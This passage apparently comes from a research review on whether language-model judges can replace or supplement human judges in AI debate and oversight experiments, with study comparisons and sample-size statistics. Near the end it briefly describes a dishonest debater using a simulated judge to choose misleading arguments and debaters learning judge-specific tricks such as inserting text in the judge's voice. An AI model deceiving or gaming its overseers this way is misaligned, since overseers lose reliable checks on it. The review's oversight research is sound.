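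In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate seemed to help mainly by keeping people from being talked out of right answers. Rahman's human results give this pattern some support, but only among the mainstream judges, who made up half of the total. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. The sceptical judges showed no significant difference of this kind.

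### Debates that helped people and hurt some models

Carro and colleagues made the widest comparison, using eight models to judge debates that had no hidden text. Each topic appeared twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, and the models answered before and after reading, as people did. The researchers first ran the judges "unconditioned", meaning without assigning them any belief.

The published percentages for people and the five commercial models correspond to these counts:

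| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |

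Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement was significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = .068), but its result clearly differed from that of people, who gained 16.3 points while it lost 6.3. The difference is 22.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 33.

The three small open models all lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's loss was significant. Much of the problem came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These judges largely favoured whoever spoke first, so their results are weak evidence of how people respond to arguments.

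The experiment is less informative about whether people and models rank debate and consultancy differently. The team tested consultancy on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was 76.6% accurate after consultancy and 79.0% accurate after debate. The interval for that 2.4-point difference runs from about −6 to 11 points. The human comparison was also inconclusive, so people and models could rank the two methods the same way or in opposite ways.

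After a consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they were no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell from 85 to 81, so using it to predict whether consultancy makes people overconfident would have given the wrong answer.

### Giving a model a false belief

Half the people began with false general beliefs, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The models rarely shared these beliefs, so Carro's team tried to induce them, mainly with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model it was a judge with a certain belief and should "respond authentically from this perspective". When asking for the verdict, the team told the model to rely on this belief and the debate and to ignore its general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

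On the open models, they also tried adding demographic details and a method called persona capping, which alters the model's internal activations. The team first recorded activations while the model played characters likely to hold the belief, such as a person with a lifelong fear of flying. Subtracting the model's average activations as an ordinary assistant gave a direction v for that kind of character. During judging, they replaced each activation h in eight layers with

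h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v. The formula changes nothing if this value is at least the threshold τ, and otherwise raises it to τ. The model can then never drift too far from the character.

With capping alone, the models' answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt and 79% for all three methods together. Capping also damaged Gemma's knowledge, since even the version meant to hold true beliefs became less accurate than the unaltered model. Debate didn't significantly improve any open model under any method.

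For the commercial models, the results of the system prompt depended heavily on which belief it assigned:

| Judge | True belief, before and after | False belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
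| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

People with false beliefs improved by 24 points, more than any model did, though neither human group's gain was significant by itself. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, with significant overall gains of seven and ten points. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate when they had a false belief. A researcher who used one of these four models in place of people would have reached a different conclusion depending on the model.

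### Voting

Carro's team also grouped human judges who had read the same debate into threes after the fact. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When each vote was weighted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both methods), the best final result of any human protocol.

Most of the extra gain from voting is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

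p²(3 − 2p)

If voters judge independently, a majority vote is less accurate than the individual voters when they are right less than half the time, and more accurate when they are right more than half the time. Debate raised the accuracy of individuals in these groups by 13 points. A rise of that size from 45% to 58% would become a rise from 43% to 62% for majorities, almost exactly what the team found. Voting makes the effect of debate look larger because it lowers the first score and raises the second.

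Groups made from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with induced beliefs gained only about three points, with or without weighting, and neither gain was significant. The contrast with human groups was greatest when two of the three judges had a false belief. Under simple majority voting, those human groups went from 19.4% to 41.7% correct, while the model groups stayed at 12.1%. Adding more copies didn't produce a significant improvement.

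Khan and colleagues had found a similar difference. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and also helped after consultancies. Pooling repeated verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by about four points after debates but slightly lowered it after consultancies. Pooling can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but copies of a model tend to repeat the same mistake.

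Model judges may benefit more from discussion when the panel mixes different models. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the personas. Discussion had no measurable effect on human groups, whose accuracy stayed at about 62%, so even the mixed panel did not reproduce the human result.

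### Why the results diverged

Much of the contrast between people and Claude Sonnet 4 may come from their starting points, since a judge who begins at 85% has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If A is the accuracy before a debate, a the share of right answers that the judge abandons and c the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects, accuracy afterwards is

A(1 − a) + (1 − A)c

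People and Claude Sonnet 4 each abandoned about 10.5% of their right answers. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers and Claude corrected 18%, but Claude had only 28 to correct, and the difference isn't significant. If people had started at Claude's accuracy of 85% and kept their own switching rates, they would have fallen to about 81%. If Claude had started at people's accuracy of 41% and kept its rates, it would have risen to about 47%, and the gap between their changes in accuracy would have shrunk from about 23 points to ten.

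GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all corrected a larger share of their errors than people did, so the title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is misleading about these three models. However, they made few errors, so these shares come from small samples. Because each subject appeared twice, 14 wrong answers may come from only seven subjects.

The calculation assumes that switching rates would stay the same at a different starting accuracy, which is doubtful. Many of the human participants' right answers were guesses, while most of the models' right answers probably reflected knowledge and should have been harder to change. No expert checked the answer key, so some of the models' answers marked wrong may have been correct, and a good debate would not change those. Starting accuracy also can't explain why GPT-5.2 gained accuracy and Claude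 Sonnet 4 lost it, since both began at about 85%.

Khan's results support the idea that the judge's starting point matters. The story was hidden from the model judge, so it began near chance with no induced belief, and debate helped it as much as it helped people. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when the judge has to revise a belief.

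Another possible explanation is that a belief assigned by a prompt isn't like one that a person holds. The models followed their assigned beliefs more strictly than people followed their own. Before the debate, models' specific answers matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 errors when it had no assigned belief, but its accuracy fell to 5.6% when it was assigned a false one. It may have been playing the role better, since each debater argued from one of the two general beliefs and the debate would make it clearer which answer fit the role. The team acknowledges that the instructions to keep the belief and to revise it may have conflicted. However, the use of assigned beliefs can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models lost accuracy without one.

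Carro's team also propose that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the open models were too weak to follow it. The proposal fits the results of Kenton and colleagues but does not easily explain the team's own. GPT-5.2 is a later and generally stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have been even closer to the debater, yet it was the only model judge that improved. People, who supposedly had the largest gap, also improved. The team varied only the judges, who differ in many ways besides the size of the gap.

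### An experiment that could separate these explanations

A better test would give people and models the same debates about facts that became public after the models' training ended. Both should start near 50% accuracy, so researchers would not need to induce beliefs. If the models gained as much as people, starting accuracy would explain most of the divergence. The experiment should also include people who know the original topics well enough to start near 85%. Finding that those people gained nothing or lost a few points would support the same conclusion.

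Researchers could test induced beliefs by training a copy of a model on documents that state the false belief, then checking that it repeats the belief without being asked to play a role. If role-playing is the problem, debates should correct this copy more often than a copy given the belief in a system prompt. Researchers could test the capability gap by keeping the judges and questions fixed and varying how capable the debaters are. The debaters would need the source documents in every condition, because otherwise a change of topic would also change how much they knew.

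Running the model judges in this experiment costs little. About a quarter of Carro's human judges changed their answer during a debate. At that rate, each condition would need about 190 people and many questions to detect a ten-point difference between the human gain and a precisely measured model gain.

Some of the work needs no new participants. Carro's team published their data, so anyone could check whether people and models made mistakes on the same topics. The paper compares only overall accuracy and accuracy within each belief group.

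### Experts and ratings of text

No published study appears to have had domain experts and models judge the same debates. The human judges in all three experiments were non-experts. It is therefore unknown whether a model could replace the 104 experts in the earlier budget. Results from non-experts are a poor guide, because an expert may already know the answer, as the models often did, and may notice errors that both non-experts and models would miss.

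The closest evidence comes from work on rating text. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human annotations, and tested how well 11 models reproduced those annotations. Agreement varied greatly between datasets and depended partly on the annotators' expertise. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a model against human judgments before using it as an evaluator. A model that matches lay judges of debates may not match experts.

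*Debatable Intelligence* found that some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with each other. Its subject is closer to that of oversight research, but its task is less like oversight because a rating of a speech's quality has no correct answer. A model could match people's ratings perfectly and still differ from them in how often a well-made false argument misleads it.

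| Study | Task | Judges | Grade tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about a hidden story | 21 people; four models | Ranking | Agreed on debate over consultancy, but not on questioning the debaters |
| | | | Effect size | Same gain over no help; the model's gain over consultancy was twice as large |
| | | | Optimisation, in part | Inconclusive |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 68 people; GPT-4o with and without personas; Qwen | Ranking | Agreed |
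| | | | Effect size | Qwen's gain over consultancy was nearly twice as large |
| | | | Errors | Modest agreement after debates; personas helped only with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about science and technology | 507 human decisions; eight models | Ranking | Inconclusive |
| | | | Effect size | People gained; models ranged from gains to large losses |
| *Debatable Intelligence* | Rating debate speeches | Human annotators; several models | Agreement on ratings | Some models matched people; strong ones scored lower |
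| JUDGE-BENCH | Rating text in 20 datasets | Annotators of varying expertise; 11 models | Agreement on ratings | Varied with the task and the annotators' expertise |

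## Simulated participants in social science

Social scientists have compared simulated participants with real ones in more than a hundred experiments, far more than oversight researchers have. In many of these experiments, participants read a message and then state an opinion, which is close to what a judge does after a debate.

### Predicting the effects of messages

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. The team collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Each prompt described an imaginary American, presented the text that one group in the experiment had read, and asked the original question. The team predicted each effect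 by subtracting one group's average simulated answer from the other's. Predicted and actual effects correlated at r = 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

GPT-4 might simply have reproduced results from its training data. The team's later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), addresses this possibility with experiments that were unpublished and not online when the training data ended. The correlation stayed high for those too. This version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

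GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026), a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. A team that used such predictions to choose its sample size would collect far too few judgments. The same would happen if it relied on the exaggerated gap that Khan's model judge showed.

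The correlation was also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions against each other, usually with the same goal, such as getting people vaccinated. Choosing between versions of debate is a similar problem, because every version is meant to raise accuracy and the differences between them may be small. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as GPT-4 on the megastudies. In the study as a whole, combining human and model forecasts worked better than using either alone. An oversight team with ten protocols and money to test two could therefore ask colleagues as well as a model for predictions, which costs almost nothing.

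In *Centaur* (2024), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of choices that people made in psychology experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) credits the resulting model, Centaur, with better predictions for participants and experiments outside its training data. Good predictions don't necessarily mean that Centaur reaches its choices the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how people interpret Centaur's success and argues that anyone evaluating a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data carefully.

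A simulated judge could be useful even if it reached its verdicts in a very different way from people, as long as the verdicts matched theirs. But a version of Centaur for debate would need training on many human verdicts. Oversight researchers have collected only a few thousand for debates in which the two sides answer each other, and did so under different rules.

### Imitating particular people

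A digital twin is a model that answers as one specific person, using a record of that person's earlier answers. If twins worked, a team could recruit its judges once and test every later protocol on their twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the broadest test so far. They used a public dataset of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, abilities and finances. They invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and put the same questions to their digital twins. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

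| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of about 0.75 is only about 0.12 higher than random answers score (0.629). A model with no information about the person achieved nearly nine-tenths of that improvement. Giving the model the full record instead of 14 demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .37). The full record did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also do so. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and a researcher would learn little from the twins about which judges a particular argument would mislead.

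The twins' average answers weren't very close to people's either. They were off by 0.352 standard deviations, about the typical error of an average taken from eight real people. Peng and colleagues put the number at roughly ten people. The twins are therefore a poor replacement for participants when a team would normally measure an outcome on several hundred people, though they may give a useful first guess.

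An earlier test of twins from the same dataset had seemed more promising. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, or about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again. However, the test didn't compare the twins with simpler personas, so it couldn't measure how much the personal records contributed. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

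More recent models have similar problems. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center reports using Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of the people who had answered three of its surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average. Among the twins, 46% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 34% of people. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 95% of twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of people.

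Pew had hoped that twins would preserve some of the variety of human opinion. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that each twin answers separately, so two twins with similar profiles can give different answers. In practice they rarely did. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with people. For example, 11% of Americans said that abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the twins did. On a subset of questions, the direction of the error depended on the model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 making the public look more extreme than it is and Claude Opus 4.6 making it look more moderate.

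Lack of variety is a serious defect in simulated judges. An argument that misleads 30% of people might mislead almost none or almost all of the simulated judges. Pooling their verdicts would then correct few mistakes, as happened when Khan's and Carro's teams pooled verdicts from copies of one model.

Pew's findings are compatible with those of Hewitt's team because Pew compared the answers themselves, while Hewitt's team compared differences between groups. If a simulation overstates accuracy by ten points under both debate and consultancy, the errors cancel and the comparison is still correct. But the errors can also differ between conditions, as in the experiments by Khan and Rahman, where models exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy.

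### Why a high correlation can hide poor predictions

A model can rank messages perfectly but mispredict their effects and how individual readers respond. In this invented example, four readers each see three messages, and the numbers are the points each reader's opinion moves. For each message, the model predicts the same movement for every reader.

| Message | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Real average | Prediction for everyone |
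|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The model's predicted average effects are all twice the real ones, but the two sets of averages still correlate perfectly (r = 1) because doubling every number in one set doesn't change a correlation. The model also doesn't distinguish between Ana and Ben. Its predictions for individual readers are off by 3 points on average, which is worse than the 2.7-point error from predicting that no message would have any effect.

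Averaging over readers removes the individual differences that the model misses, so average responses are easier to predict than individual ones. This helps a researcher who only wants to know which message works best, but not one who wants to know which readers are vulnerable to it.

Studies of twins can also report different correlations because they calculate them differently. Peng and colleagues mention an earlier study of more than 1,000 twins, built from two-hour interviews, that reported a much higher correlation than theirs. That study correlated each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. A twin can score well on this measure by giving high answers to questions where nearly everyone does, and low answers where nearly everyone does. Peng's team correlated answers across people for each question, so twins scored well only if they predicted how each person differed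 from the others.

If simulated answers vary too little, an effect can look too large even when the simulation gets the average change right. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a message moves real and simulated readers by the same 2 points, but the standard deviation is 20 points among the real readers and 10 among the simulated ones. The standardised effect is then 0.1 for the real readers and 0.2 for the simulated ones.

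*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated many psychology and management experiments with language models as the participants, and found standardised effects two to three times as large as the human ones. In 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one. Some of those original studies were presumably too small to detect a real effect, but it seems unlikely that most were. Early debate experiments with people had null results, so if Parrish and colleagues had simulated their judges, they might well have reported that debate works.

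### Simulated readers of arguments

The social-science experiment closest to debate is Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2024). Durmus and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a claim, gave them an argument written by a person or a model, and asked again. They measured an argument's persuasiveness by how much agreement changed. Within each size class, every new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those written by people.

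Durmus's team also tried to replace human readers with models, which rated claims before and after reading an argument. The models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with people's. This is discouraging for using models to simulate human judges, since these models only had to read one argument and report a change of opinion. However, the experiment used models from early 2024, and someone should repeat it with current ones.

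*Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding great news "on its face". Its author had concluded that automated persuasion depends heavily on generating many texts and using only the best, which requires a way to identify them. By the same reasoning, if a simulated judge is bad at predicting what persuades people, researchers who train a debater against it will underestimate how badly a debater trained against people could mislead people.

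A later test, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), looks more favourable. It used a collection of debates with votes and information about the voters. Models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at predicting whether an argument would appeal to a particular individual. The combined predictions of several models were better than people's.

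These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The people in this comparison had the difficult task of guessing what another person had found convincing, so a model that guesses as well as they did may still be a poor substitute for that person.

Researchers could also score the text itself. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) score how persuasive a text's language is. This measures style and doesn't show whether readers change their minds. Such a score might flag a debater that is drifting towards empty rhetoric, but it couldn't replace a verdict, since a plainly worded lie would score low and might still win.

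### Where judging a debate differs

A debate judge reads arguments and may change her mind, as participants did in the experiments by Hewitt's and Durmus's teams. This similarity gives some reason to expect that a model can pick out protocols with large effects. But opinion questions usually have no correct answer, so knowing more than the participants does little harm to a model's simulation of them. In a debate about a question of fact, however, a simulated judge has to lack the knowledge that a real judge lacks.

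Pew's twins answered factual questions correctly much more often than people did. When asked which of several rights the First Amendment guarantees, 52% of Americans and 98% of twins answered correctly. On a question about the purpose of NATO, the figures were 56% and 99%. People were also about four times as likely as the twins to say they were not sure. Peng's team lists excessive rationality as one of five ways in which twins distort human behaviour, and Rahman's persona judges also outperformed the people they were supposed to imitate. A judge who already knows the answer can learn little from a debate, so simulated judges are better suited to questions about a text they cannot see.

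Expert judges would be harder to simulate, and these experiments provide little evidence about them because most of the evidence comes from samples of the general American public. Even within that population, Bickley notes, GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others. A simulated cardiologist would need a cardiologist's knowledge as well as the gaps and habits of real cardiologists. Because twins strongly exaggerate what is typical of a group, a model might instead simulate a textbook cardiologist who never forgets a drug interaction.

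Survey experiments also lack an adaptive opponent. Researchers wrote the messages in Hewitt's archive for human readers, before anyone simulated those readers, so none of the messages were designed to exploit GPT-4's errors. If a debater in training tries a thousand speeches and keeps the one the simulated judge rates highest, that speech will tend to be one whose effect on people the simulation overestimates. The correlation for speeches selected this way could be far below 0.85, even if the simulation is accurate for ordinary messages.

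Using simulated participants to select messages could harm people even if the simulation is only roughly accurate. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set. A dishonest debater could similarly use a simulated judge to choose which of its misleading arguments to try on a real judge.

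## Combining few human judgments with many model judgments

A model judge that isn't good enough to replace people can still make a small human study more precise if people judge some of the same debates. The model judges thousands of debates, people judge a random sample of them, and researchers use the sample to estimate how far the model's average is from the human average. Survey statisticians have long used this idea. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system, however inaccurate.

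### Correcting the model's average

Suppose a team wants to know how often people judge debates correctly under some protocol. In this invented example, a model judges 5,200 debates with known answers. The team picks 200 of them at random and has one person judge each. The 200 debates turn out as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 126 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 26 | 34 |

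People are right in 70% of these debates and the model in 76%, so the model's accuracy is six points too high as an estimate of theirs. On the other 5,000 debates, the model is right 78% of the time. Subtracting the six points gives an estimate of 72% for people. In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = f̄_N − (f̄_n − Ȳ)

where n is the number of debates that both judged (200) and N is the number that only the model judged (5,000). Ȳ is the people's accuracy on the n debates, f̄_n is the model's accuracy on the same debates, and f̄_N is its accuracy on the other N. The part in brackets is the correction. The variance of the estimate is

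Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N

where Y is 1 if the person judged a debate correctly and 0 otherwise, and f is the same for the model. The 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The second term is tiny when N is large, so precision depends mostly on how much the difference between model and person varies from debate to debate.

In the example, this interval is ±6.2 points, compared with ±6.4 points from the 200 human judgments alone, so adding 5,200 model judgments barely narrowed it. The model and the people agree on 80% of the debates, but mostly because both are usually right, and the correlation between their results is only 0.5. When people and the model are about equally accurate, this version of the method helps only if the correlation is above 0.5.

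Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the model's judgments a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the model results, and with λ = 1 it is the original estimate. When N is very large, the best weight is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), the covariance of the human and model results divided by the variance of the model results. In the example the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 71% and shrinks the interval to ±5.5 points.

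The method can save a lot of human work when predictions are good. In one test, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues asked whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 images labelled by people when a computer-vision model labelled the rest, and 449 without the model. The savings were smaller in a study of gene expression, where the number of labels needed fell from 900 to 764. When the team treated predictions as real measurements, the resulting intervals missed the true value in every application.

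### What 200 human judgments become

With unlimited model judgments and the best weight, the variance is Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between human and model results on the same debate. The n human judgments are then worth

n / (1 − r²)

judgments without a model. The next table applies this to a study with 200 independent human judgments per protocol. The last column is its power to detect a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, which takes about 355 judgments per protocol for the usual 80%.

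| r | Each human judgment is worth | 200 are worth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 220 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 556 | 94% |

Because the formula squares r, a weak correlation is nearly useless. Turning 200 judgments into 355 takes a correlation of about 0.66.

Oversight papers don't normally report r, but the results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate. After debates, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people on 67.9% of claims, and each was right about 70% of the time. If GPT-4o was as accurate on those claims as it was overall, r was about 0.24, and adding many model judgments to 200 human ones would give the same precision as about 212 human judgments alone. After consultancies, GPT-4o and people agreed about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, so the model's judgments would have added nothing.

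Better models may not raise r much, because people disagree with each other. Suppose the chance that a randomly chosen person judges a debate correctly averages 70% and varies between debates with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that predicted this chance exactly for every debate still couldn't predict which people would judge a given debate wrongly. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.44 with individual human judgments, so combining them with 200 human judgments would give an estimate about as precise as 247 human judgments alone. A correlation of 0.8 is only possible if, on most debates, nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong.

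The weight λ also has to come from somewhere, and teams usually estimate it from the same few human judgments. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This holds for large samples. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with few human labels the method can do worse than ignoring the model. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this happens. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if r is greater than

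1 / √(n − 2)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, this threshold is a rule of thumb. It is only 0.07 with 200 human judgments, but 0.35 with ten per protocol, as in each NYU code pilot.

Small samples can also make the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 87% of the time. One remedy is to estimate λ on half of the human judgments, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold for r to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.10 for 200 judgments. The increase is small, and a team with a few dozen human judgments should probably either use this method or leave the model out.

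### Choosing the two sample sizes

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this reasoning into a planning method. She criticises the usual practice of checking that a model agrees with some expert ratings, then discarding those ratings and relying on the model alone. In her design, the model rates every item and people rate a random subset. The analysis uses both sets of ratings, so the model can be useful even if it doesn't agree closely with people.

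The planner starts with n*, the number of human judgments the study would need without a model. If N is now the total number of items the model rates, including those that people also rate, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human judgments:

n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

To match the precision of n* = 200 human ratings when r² = 0.7, a study with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ones. A team that can collect 100 human ratings needs 400 model ratings. The number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − r²), which is 60 here, no matter how many model ratings are added. But an r² of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84. At the correlation of 0.24 estimated from Rahman's debates, the study with 2,000 model ratings would need 190 human ones.

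The plan depends on an accurate estimate of r², which normally comes from a pilot. If a pilot of 30 debates finds r = 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73. For a target of 355 judgments and ten times as many model judgments, the required human sample could then be anywhere from 176 to 346. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value of r² or checking a range of values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, a 2026 paper, comes with free software for this type of calculation.

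Kim also considers two kinds of items, one where the model predicts human ratings well and one where it doesn't. Suppose there are 500 of each, with r² of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is again 200. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so using different rates saves little here. Across the cases Kim examined, it saved at most 12.9%. A bad split can require many more ratings. For example, it takes 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second, 195 in total, to match the precision of the 94.

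In Kim's examples, each rating covers a single output and comes from one person, and she leaves multi-turn conversations to later work. She also warns that human ratings may be an unreliable standard. This matters less in an oversight experiment, where researchers want to know what people decide, including their mistakes, and can check those decisions against an answer key.

### How the correction can go wrong

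The debates that people judge have to be sampled at random, or at least with known probabilities. If people judge only the shorter debates because these cost less, the correction will be right only for short debates. Suppose the model's accuracy is three points above people's in short debates and 15 points above in long ones. If half of all debates are long, the team should subtract nine points but would subtract only three. If the probabilities are known, the team can correct for uneven sampling. For example, if it sends people one in ten short debates and one in 40 long ones, it can count each long one four times as heavily. Even a random sample can become unrepresentative if judges abandon the long debates halfway through.

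The model's predictions must also be independent of the human judgments that correct them. If a team adjusted the model's instructions until its verdicts matched those of its 200 people, the remaining difference on those 200 debates would be misleadingly small, and so would the correction. Adjusting the instructions on other debates avoids this problem. Human judges who secretly consult a chatbot cause a similar error. If 30% of them copy the verdicts of the model being corrected, a true difference of six points looks like 4.2, and the correlation between human and model verdicts looks higher than it is.

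The formulas so far also treat human judgments as independent, which they aren't when each judge decides many debates. A model can predict that a debate is confusing, but not that a particular judge is careless. With m judgments per judge and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ becomes

1 − r² + (m − 1)ρ

If each judge makes 20 judgments and judgments by the same judge have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the variance of the average is 2.9 times what it would be with independent judgments. Adding many judgments from a model whose correlation with human judgments is r = 0.5 lowers this multiple only to 2.65. Each human judgment is then worth 1.09 judgments without the model, compared with 1.33 if the human judgments were independent. Even at r = 0.8, it is worth 1.28 instead of 2.8.

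This makes the method much less attractive for expert studies, where savings would matter most. The earlier budget of $230,880 paid for 104 experts who each judged 20 cases. A model with r = 0.5 would reduce the number of experts to about 95 and save roughly $20,000. The method works best with many people who each judge one or two debates, and they usually cost less than experts.

### After the debaters have been trained

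A correction applies only to the kind of debates it was measured on. Suppose a developer finds that the model judge is right 78% of the time and people 72%, then trains debaters to win the model's approval. Debaters arguing for false answers may discover tricks that work only on the model, such as inserting comments in the judge's own voice. If the model's accuracy falls to 65% while people's stays at 72%, the old six-point correction will underestimate people's accuracy at 59%. Overestimating it is more dangerous. If the new arguments reduce people's accuracy to 60% while the model's stays at 78%, the developer will still believe people are right 72% of the time.

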